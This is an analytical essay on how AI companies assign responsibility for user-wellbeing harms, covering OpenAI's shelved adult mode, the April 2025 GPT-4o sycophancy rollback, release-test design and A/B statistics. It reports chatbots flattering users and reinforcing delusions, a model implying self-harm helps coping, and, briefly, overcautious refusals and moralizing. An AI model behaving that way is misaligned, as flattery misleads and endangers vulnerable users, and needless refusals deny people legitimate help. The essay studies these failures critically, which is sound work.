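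A company can meet a 5% growth target by giving better answers, and nothing in the published accounts shows that Turley asked anyone to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and regards people's return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But an owner who reported to Turley that October would have known that the last big safety improvement had apparently reduced usage, and that proposing another could make the target harder to reach. OpenAI also publicly cites its daily and weekly user numbers as proof of its growth, as in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

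Appealing to a more senior executive would not necessarily help. Since July 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has led both the product teams and the company's strategy for selling its products, Zeff reported. A product-side owner would therefore need protection that does not depend on the boss's goodwill, such as a bonus not tied to growth and a wellbeing target set by someone outside the product organization.

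### Inside policy

Product policy staff can consult clinicians, write standards before an emergency, and apply them across many products. Trust and safety staff can read flagged conversations and have experience investigating what happened to a particular person. Neither group normally has a growth target. These teams are also where a company is most likely to find someone who understands both mania and how to write a workable rule.

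Other teams may treat what policy staff write merely as advice. OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations tested whether they would between October 2025 and March 2026. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, and from other outlets' summaries of those reports.

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, pediatrics and human-computer interaction. The council had held its first formal session the week before. Its members were to check OpenAI's approach regularly and discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, but OpenAI kept responsibility for the decisions. Some members had already advised OpenAI informally. They helped choose which parental controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone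 of the message parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He had not warned his staff, some of whom were frustrated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. The chief executive had already promised the feature to the public, so the council could advise on how to introduce it but could not have prevented it without embarrassing him.

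Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Many adults read erotica without coming to harm, and it is hard to justify a company forbidding them to write it with a chatbot. The Journal reported that he had also suggested the feature would bring growth and revenue. That is a legitimate aim for a business, but it gives him an interest in the decision.

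Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. She also thought that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her around the beginning of January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI says that she discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister calls the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

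Outsiders can't settle that dispute. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, Beiermeister, whose department wrote the rules for its products, had objected to a product, and her colleagues had kept building it. Sara Johansen, who now handles mental health policy, works in Beiermeister's former department and should want a written explanation of what happens when she objects.

That same January, OpenAI briefed the Expert Council on the feature. All eight council members opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). They expected erotic chats to make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and they expected minors to get access to the feature. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company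 had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Data supported the council's warning about minors. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, and at one point this software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults, although many would never look for erotica. OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof. The council's other fear, about dependence, rested more on professional judgment and individual cases, because nobody could have studied the effects of a feature ChatGPT had never offered.

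OpenAI's employees also worried that users might become compulsive, ask for increasingly extreme material, or withdraw from real relationships. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes involving illegal acts, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI said it would first carry out long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people. The feature still had no launch date on September 6, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia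 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

The council got the outcome it wanted, but its objection probably wasn't the main reason. OpenAI continued with the feature for about two months after the council unanimously objected. In the meantime, some investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that this may have been the deciding factor. The engineering problems and employees' doubts would also have counted against launching. If the feature had been easy to build and very profitable, OpenAI might well have launched it despite the same objections from the council.

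The council should not have had a veto, because its members work elsewhere, see what OpenAI shows them, and don't answer to the adults whose requests they would refuse. OpenAI needed someone on its staff who had to decide whether the evidence was good enough before Altman announced anything. That person would probably have asked for research on attachment and a more accurate age check, which is close to what OpenAI settled on five months later.

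### What earlier ethics staff told researchers

Beiermeister and the council had prominent positions, but technology companies have for years employed people who give plenty of advice and have little authority. Researchers were interviewing such employees well before ChatGPT.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle the ethical side of their companies' products. They called these employees "ethics owners", though few had the authority to act on a harm. Three beliefs common in the industry restricted what they could do: that talented engineers could work out ethics for themselves, that any problem should have a technical fix, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Someone who wanted a product changed therefore had to find a business reason for it. That may be possible when a harm annoys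 customers, but it may be harder when the harm is dependence, because dependent users are often loyal customers.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) draws on interviews with people who worked on responsible AI. Much of the work they described was a response to pressure on the company from outsiders, such as journalists. Staff also struggled because their employers judged them by measures designed for other kinds of work.

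*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, is the closest match to recent events. It identifies three obstacles to ethics work in companies. Companies organize their work around launches, so a concern that might delay one gets low priority. They reward what they can measure, and ethical concerns are hard to measure. They also reorganize so often that ethics staff lose the contacts and knowledge they depend on. As a result, employees who raise a problem take a personal risk, particularly if they belong to a marginalized group.

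All three studies rely on what employees chose to tell researchers, and frustrated people may be more willing to talk. The studies also predate most wellbeing work on chatbots. But OpenAI's recent history fits the third obstacle fairly well. Besides Superalignment, it closed a team on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and another, called Mission Alignment, in February 2026. By mid-August 2026 it had also lost its heads of safety and ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In April 2025, a former employee had already told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

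A wellbeing owner who relies on personal influence will lose much of it in each reorganization. Written authority lasts longer, because a new boss has to take it away deliberately.

### A separate office that can stop a launch

An owner in a separate office could delay a launch without needing permission from the people who want it. The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority for this reason. The office's head could report to the chief executive or the board, have a budget that the product organization can't cut, and earn the same whether or not a model ships on time.

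The staff of such an office would learn about a model from tests that other people designed, often late in its development. Their main power would be to refuse approval, which is of little use against harms from a model already on sale or a feature that nobody thought to send for review. Product staff may also stop looking for problems themselves if they think finding them is the office's job.

At OpenAI, the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group have come closest to this arrangement, though for catastrophic risks and with OpenAI's leadership making the final decision. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people handling biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that the research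 leaders for the team's subjects all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its earlier article, apologized, and said it understood the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

The two accounts agree on much. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but said nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff by subject. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The remaining dispute is largely over whether several specialists who report to the head of safety, without a leader of their own, still make up a team. In judging the company, the more important questions are who can assess the combined risks and who can stop a release. OpenAI answered neither in its denial, though it named the executive in charge for the first time.

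Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Chen made the same argument, and it has merit, since a specialist in biological weapons may well do better work beside the people who build the model. TNW raised the concern that no single team now had an overall view of the risks.

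Dividing the work by subject would probably cause more problems for wellbeing than it does for catastrophic risks. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are fairly distinct, but a user who is becoming deluded may also be growing dependent on the chatbot and thinking about suicide. If a company assigned these harms to three separate teams of specialists, each team would see only part of what was happening to that user.

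Cost is not a major obstacle for a company of OpenAI's size. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarizes how Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, described the company's safety groups during Elon Musk's court battle with OpenAI. The groups work on guardrails and tests, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. A wellbeing office with ten staff would be about 5% of the size of that 200-person workforce.

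Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) offers a way to combine placements, adapting a risk management model that is common in banking. The first line is the managers and staff who build and run the products, and who are responsible for the risks they create. The second line is risk specialists who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board. The problem with wellbeing harms is that no team covers them, and Schuett argues that the model could help a company find such gaps.

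Under the three lines model, people who want safety close to research and people who want it independent are both right, because they are describing different jobs. The staff who can fix a harm should be responsible for fixing it, and someone with different incentives should be able to tell them when they haven't. But many banks had some version of the three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, so having the structure on paper is not enough.

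In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues separately for the third line, internal audit. Auditors who are independent of senior management could tell the board which safety practices don't work and hear concerns from employees. He concedes that auditing slows a company down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that auditors may not recognize a bad practice.

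Employees may need such a channel. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, warned its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Their work concerned frontier risks, but the dismissals might also make a wellbeing researcher hesitate to raise a concern with people outside their usual circle.

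### Dividing the decisions about one harm

No company has published results that allow a comparison of the four placements, so the choice has to rest on argument and a few well-reported episodes. The best arrangement for most large companies is probably to put the owner close to the people who shape the model's replies and give the veto to a separate office. The owner can then prevent harm instead of just objecting to it, and the office can step in when the owner gives in to deadline pressure.

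The table below applies this to a single harm at a hypothetical company, where a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion during a long conversation. The wellbeing owner works in model research and has engineers in the product organization reserved for wellbeing work. The safety office reports to the board.

| Decision | Who decides | Who does the work | Who must be consulted | Who can veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
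| What counts as reinforcing a delusion, and how often is too often | Owner | Model policy staff | Outside clinicians, model behavior team | Safety office |
| How to measure it in tests and in real use | Owner | Safety researchers, data scientists | Product staff, privacy lawyers | Safety office |
| Whether to retrain the model so that it agrees less | Owner | Staff who train the model | Model behavior team, outside clinicians | Safety office |
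| Whether to add or change a break reminder | Owner | Reserved product engineers | Growth staff, outside clinicians | Only the chief executive |
| Whether to release a new version | Head of product | Product and research staff | Owner | Safety office |

The table's second column lists one person or post for each decision. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, which still allowed romantic conversations with children, so the table gives most teams a right to comment and very few a right to approve. Teams that must be consulted should have a deadline, and the owner should be free to go ahead if they miss it. Otherwise a busy team could block a change by not replying.

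Suppose the company's researchers find, as OpenAI's did, that the heaviest users are doing worst, and they take the finding to the owner and suggest a break reminder. Growth staff object that the study is small and that reminders will irritate people who are only working late. Both objections deserve consideration, and the owner might order a one-month trial that shows reminders to half of the users in very long sessions, or might reject the idea. Either way, the researchers would have a decision within weeks, would know who made it and why, and would not have to guess how hard to push.

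Suppose next that the trial has little effect, and the owner decides to retrain the model to challenge grandiose beliefs. The new version reinforces delusions less often, but the model behavior team complains that it now argues with novelists about their plots. Anthropic seems to have faced a similar trade-off when it reduced its small model's tendency to push back. The owner has to decide how to balance these two faults. The safety office has no say over how charming the model is, but it can refuse a version that exceeds the limit the owner set earlier. It can also veto the limit itself, because an owner who works among researchers with a launch date to meet might be tempted to set a lenient one.

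The arrangement depends on resources, which a table can't show. If the company moves the engineers reserved for wellbeing to other projects in every competitive emergency, the owner will be able to do little with their authority over reminders. The board or the safety office should therefore protect those engineers' time, and internal auditors could check once a year whether they spent it on wellbeing.

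A company with 40 employees can't staff all of these columns. It could make its head of engineering the owner and give the veto to a founder or board member who isn't in charge of growth. A company that sells AI companions might prefer an owner in the product organization, because the people who write its characters work there and the greatest danger to its customers is emotional reliance. Whichever team the owner belongs to, one person should be responsible for both delusion and reliance, since the same user may suffer from both.

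The chief executive can overrule everyone in the table, which is reasonable because somebody has to settle disputes and a safety office can be wrong. The board can still require the chief executive to send it written reasons for overruling a veto. It should apply the same rule to public promises. Altman announced adult mode before his own staff knew about it, and no division of responsibilities among them could have helped unless he had to ask first.

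## Giving wellbeing a say in launch decisions

A safety office can use its veto well only if someone tests each release for harm to users and shows the office the results. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, it had no release test for flattery. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted a week after the release, explains how the company came to release the update. Employees later gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries an account that differs on one important point.

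### How the update passed its checks

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to change its personality or make it more helpful. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the engineers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, and others reward safe answers or ones that users like. The chatbot's character depends heavily on how much weight the engineers give each signal.

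For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An engineer responsible for only one change would have had no reason to object, so someone had to examine the combined model.

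OpenAI's staff did examine it, in four ways.

| Check | What staff looked at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations (tests on prepared prompts) | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
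| A/B test (some users get the new version, others keep the old one) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI had told models to avoid it in its Model Spec and Anthropic had been testing for it since 2022. The evaluations a model had to pass before release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, so even a worrying result would have had no formal effect on the launch decision.

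Employees called the winning candidate HH. The Model Behavior team's unease was the only sign of a problem with HH, and it was not quantified. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't name the person who made the decision. OpenAI uses only "we" in its review.

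OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about its absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

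The version OpenAI went back to, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Allan Brooks's conversations came after the rollback, so HH cannot explain his delusion. OpenAI described GG as "more balanced". It was more balanced than HH, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and therefore no fixed standard to judge GG against.

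### Whether anyone named the problem

The two accounts differ on how clearly testers warned of sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team was uneasy about HH's over-the-top validation of users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

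Both accounts could be accurate. A Slack channel isn't part of formal testing, and a tester who complains that the model has started to gush is describing sycophancy, even without using the word. OpenAI wrote its review within days, while people were criticizing the company, but the employees spoke months later, when it was already clear that HH had been a mistake.

If the team named the problem, whoever approved the launch overrode a specific warning. If it didn't, the approver received a warning about harm presented as a remark about style, much as GM treated stalling engines as a matter of convenience. A short form on which testers named the behavior and whom it might hurt would have made that confusion less likely, and would now show whether the approver overrode a specific warning.

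### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made most of the promises below in the week after the rollback, and in October 2025 it added the one about emotional reliance and mental health emergencies.

| Promise | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even without firm numbers | Unclear, since GPT-5.1 went out with slight declines on wellbeing tests |
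| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI was still working on sycophancy after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Test new models for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Kept for GPT-5.1 and apparently for GPT-5.2 |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Outsiders can't check |
| Let volunteers try updates early | Hard to judge, because OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
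| Explain the known limitations of each update | Kept for GPT-5.1 |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept by late 2025 |

The last promise makes testing harder, because customers can now choose a "friendly" or "quirky" ChatGPT, and a good result for the default personality may not hold for the others. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and less to their immediate reactions. That should help reduce empty praise, which people tire of, but it may not help with dependence, because a user who depends on the chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

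OpenAI took nearly six months to announce its tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the model OpenAI offered in mid-August with the one it launched on October 3. In difficult conversations about mental health, the August model's replies met OpenAI's standard 27% of the time, and the October model's did so 92% of the time. For emotional reliance, the scores were 50% and 97%. OpenAI chose conversations that its models tended to handle badly, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. It also used the same written definitions to train the model and track its performance, which may make the improvement look larger than users would notice. OpenAI created these tests after launching GPT-5, so the people who approved that launch could not have seen the 27% score.

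GPT-5.1 was the first real trial of the new process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirms that staff tested the model for problems with mental health and emotional reliance before its release in November 2025. Both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance, and the faster one also did slightly worse on mental health. OpenAI released both and said it would investigate further.

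That decision was defensible, because the declines were small, the faster version still did better than the August model, and early measurements on real users pointed to an improvement for the slower version. But the card doesn't mention a score that would have stopped the release, or who judged the declines acceptable. OpenAI evidently measures these harms before launch and reports bad results, which it did not do in April, though it has not shown that a bad result can delay a launch.

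Later models mostly improved. GPT-5.2 scored higher on OpenAI's tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. In May 2026 OpenAI described tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually, over one long conversation or several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that changes to training raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention delusion, which typically develops over weeks.

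OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on all the safety evaluations with challenging prompts. Astra also improved in all six areas where OpenAI tested its treatment of users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI runs the challenging prompts to make sure that a model "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't give a passing score in the accompanying text. It is more explicit about risks from the model's own behavior, since Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it internally.

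### What Anthropic tests before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives detailed results on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders in its chapter on safeguards. Anthropic tests the model on single messages and on whole conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user following a script by the company's policy experts. It tests both the bare model that outside developers can build on and the version in its own app, which first receives a system prompt (standing instructions from Anthropic).

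| Suicide and self-harm test, Fable 5.1 | Bare model | Anthropic's app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe reply to a single risky message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Appropriate replies throughout a conversation | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A company that let only the single-message test block a release would have passed this model easily. The model scored 99.3% on that test and 60% on the conversation test, partly because the conversation test is deliberately hard and has its own grading rules. But a release should depend on the conversation test, because users who come to harm have usually had a conversation. The test also needs to be larger. Its 14-point margin of error is roughly what 50 conversations would give, and with so few, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the bare model was really worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 69%.

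Anthropic's reviewers also read transcripts and found a fault that did not show up in the scores. Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, even while discouraging it. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the app's system prompt, which partly fixed the problem. In June, it had found some regressions in the previous model's conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had largely dealt with those by updating the system prompt too.

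This is better than what OpenAI did in April 2025, because the reviewers' judgment changed the product before its release. But the system prompt protects only people who use Anthropic's app. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the model without that prompt to add comparable safeguards, which leaves part of the responsibility with firms that may have no wellbeing staff.

Anthropic's December 2025 post on wellbeing describes an automated audit in which one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grades the transcript for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Anthropic reported that its newest models at the time scored 70–85% lower on both than Opus 4.1. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers sycophancy separately from suicide risk, under an alignment assessment that is mostly about whether the model itself can be trusted. If different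 staff run the two sets of tests, someone still has to combine the results to judge how the model would treat a user who is both deluded and suicidal.

The safeguards chapter for Fable 5.1 includes no minimum score that the model had to reach for Anthropic to release it. Anthropic may have such limits internally. It has since replaced the model, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't settle whether poor wellbeing results would stop the release of a Gemini model, so someone assessing Google could ask for the wellbeing results on one recent model and the name of the person who could have stopped its release.

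### Why a trial on users misses rare harm

OpenAI trusted its A/B test in April 2025 partly because real users took part. But an ordinary A/B test is too small to detect a rare harm, even if staff look for it.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new version raises this by a fifth, to 0.084%. Among 800 million users, that would be 112,000 more people a week. If the company tests the new version on 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 who keep the old one, it can expect about 84 cases in the first group and 70 in the second.

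Chance could easily explain a difference of 14 cases. The gap between two such groups typically varies randomly by about √(70 + 84), or 12 cases, so two equally safe versions would differ by 14 or more about a quarter of the time. A trial of this size would detect the rise only about one time in five.

The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

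where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.00084, n is about 616,000.

A company with 800 million users could easily find 1.2 million for a trial. But if the new version is worse, the trial itself would harm users, because about 86 more people in the test group would show signs of psychosis or mania than if they had kept the old version. If the company's detector also wrongly flags one healthy user in every 1,000, the trial would need more users, about 1.4 million in each group. OpenAI warned that its A/B measurements of such rare events for GPT-5.1 had "wide error bars".

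A larger trial would not have stopped OpenAI from launching HH, because staff were measuring ratings, preferences and usage. Users liked HH and came back more often, so testing it on a million more people would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. Like BP's injury rate at Texas City, these figures were accurate but measured the wrong thing.

Tests with simulated conversations can be far smaller, because the harm isn't rare in them. OpenAI's October 2025 model failed 8% of the company's hard mental health conversations. To detect a rise of a fifth, to 9.6%, a company would need about 4,900 conversations with each version by the same formula, and no users would be exposed to harm. OpenAI's own test had a little over 1,000, too few to detect that rise reliably. But a fifth more failures on hard cases need not mean a fifth more harm among real users, so the company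 has to keep measuring after the launch.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes one method for doing that. AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, and the method can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. It would be weaker at detecting harm from flattery or mania, where the user's mood may keep improving until the crisis, as it might for someone who believes he has made a historic discovery.

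### A release procedure

The procedure below assumes the division of decisions proposed in the previous section, in which the wellbeing owner sets limits and the safety office has a veto.

The procedure should apply to any change that noticeably alters the chatbot's replies, including a new system prompt or personality. OpenAI considered HH a fairly subtle update and did not plan to announce it. In its review, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

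The owner sets the passing scores in writing before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent months on a model will find reasons to excuse a score that is slightly too low. Failing any of four tests blocks a release. The tests use long conversations to measure how the model handles suicide and self-harm, whether it reinforces delusion or mania, whether it encourages emotional reliance, and whether it flatters users. Staff test the version of the product customers will get, and also the bare model if the company sells access to it.

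| Finding | Effect on the release | Who can let it go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score on a blocking test is worse than the limit | Stops | Safety office if the new version is clearly safer than the current one; otherwise only the chief executive |
| A score is within the limit but clearly worse than the current version's | Stops until the owner has examined the cause | Owner, unless the safety office objects |
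| An expert tester reports a specific behavior that no test covers | Waits up to five working days for a quick test | Owner |
| The model refuses or lectures too often | Goes back to the training staff | Head of product |
| Users in an A/B test like the new version | None, and it cannot make up for a failed test | Not applicable |

The first row includes an exception because blocking a release leaves people with the old model. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5's August version scored only 27% on the test OpenAI built that autumn. A company that strictly required a score of, say, 80% would have refused to release GPT-5 and left its customers with a worse model. The safety office should be able to accept an imperfect improvement and set a date by which the owner must fix the remaining problems.

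If the chief executive overrules the office, he or she should give the board written reasons before the launch. The override should expire after a month, so the company has to fix the fault or defend the decision again.

The procedure also needs a fallback version that the company can return to if the launch goes wrong. The fallback must have passed the same tests, which GG presumably would have failed. The company should then release the new version in stages, with enough people in the first stage for it to detect a rise in harm that would justify stopping.

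For each release, the owner keeps a record of a page or two that covers:

- what changed, and which version is the fallback
- the limits, the date the owner set them, and the scores with their margins of error
- every objection, in the words of the person who made it
- who decided, and why
- known faults, and the date on which staff will compare the test results with what happened to users

Under this procedure, someone on the Model Behavior team would have written in April 2025 that HH praised users too much. The company would have delayed the release while colleagues presented HH and GG with a few hundred bad business ideas and grandiose theories and counted how often each model endorsed them. Both models would probably have done badly, and the company would have learned that it had no good version to fall back on. Delaying the release would have done less damage than rolling it back publicly.

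### Whether vague tests give everyone a veto

Product staff could reasonably object that "reinforces a delusion" and "encourages reliance" are matters of taste. When OpenAI had mental health experts judge whether a chatbot's replies were desirable, even they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A team that dislikes warm chatbots could block all of them on safety grounds. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for replies that are too discouraging or moralizing.

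This is a fair criticism of what OpenAI promised in May 2025. It committed to blocking launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" but did not say whose signals would count or how strong they had to be. If OpenAI took that literally, anyone with a bad feeling about a release could stop it, and in practice people would soon learn to ignore such feelings.

The procedure above avoids this mainly by separating delays from vetoes. A tester's hunch delays the release for at most five working days, and only if the tester can describe the behavior well enough for someone else to test it. The delay then ends unless the test confirms the hunch. Only the safety office can refuse a release, and it must cite a limit that the owner wrote down in advance.

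Disagreement among clinicians is manageable because the tests compare two versions over thousands of replies. If the clinicians judge both versions without knowing which is which, their differences of opinion affect both about equally. The comparison becomes less precise and needs more conversations, but it isn't arbitrary. The owner can also require three clinicians to reject a reply independently before counting it as a failure. That would miss some harmful replies but make the remaining failures hard to dismiss as matters of taste.

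The limit on refusals and lectures guards against excessive caution. Without it, the training staff could pass a wellbeing test with a chatbot that sends everyone to a therapist. Anthropic reports how often its models refuse harmless requests alongside how often they answer risky ones safely, and a wellbeing test needs a similar second measure.

Some vagueness will remain. An owner under pressure could still set limits that are too lenient, and a nervous owner could set limits that are impossible to meet. The company can partly check for both by using its records to count, after a year, how many delays each team asked for and how many the tests confirmed. If the model behavior team asked for ten and the tests confirmed none, the head of product has a good argument for shortening the delay. If the tests confirmed seven, the owner should turn the most common complaint into a blocking test.

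## Getting warnings from users to someone who can act

No release test covers everything people will say to a chatbot, so some harms become apparent only after launch. Users and their relatives are often the first to notice them. Whoever opens their message largely determines what the company learns from it.

| Route | Who usually gets the warning first | What they can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
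| Automated detection | Software, and sometimes no employee at all | Show a helpline, switch the user to a safer model, or pass the conversation to a reviewer |
| Human review | Trust and safety staff | Ban an account, alert a parent, or ask for an investigation |
| Support ticket | A support agent | Answer the customer, and forward the ticket if the agent knows where to send it |
| Email to an executive | The executive or an assistant | Order almost any change |
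| Outside research | A researcher at the company, or nobody | Repeat the test and propose a fix |
| Press inquiry | Press officers, then executives | Get an embarrassing fault fixed quickly |

Support agents hear from far more users than executives do but have much less power over the product. Reporters sometimes have more influence than either. After questions from Reuters, for example, Meta removed rules that allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play with children.

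### The emails that Altman forwarded

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman forwarded the emails to several deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behavior "on our radar".

So the warning had reached the most powerful person at the company, but the lieutenants apparently had no deadline and no specific decision to make. A month later OpenAI launched HH, the update that flattered users even more, and Altman announced on X that it had improved ChatGPT's personality. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone connected the emails with the launch.

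OpenAI couldn't tell from the emails how common such conversations were, since few people write to a chief executive about a revelation. Finding the others required searching ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI's investigations team searched them for wrongdoing such as fraud, but not for distress. If one of the lieutenants had asked that team to look for conversations like those in the emails, OpenAI might have had a rough count before it launched HH.

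OpenAI began to see the pattern only when it considered the emails alongside the MIT study and the failed update. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. When OpenAI presented its Intelligence and Investigations team at a public event in June 2026, the discussion was still mainly about covert influence operations, though one event is little evidence of the team's full range of work.

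### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks escaped his delusion after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then tried to tell OpenAI what had happened so that it could protect other users. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

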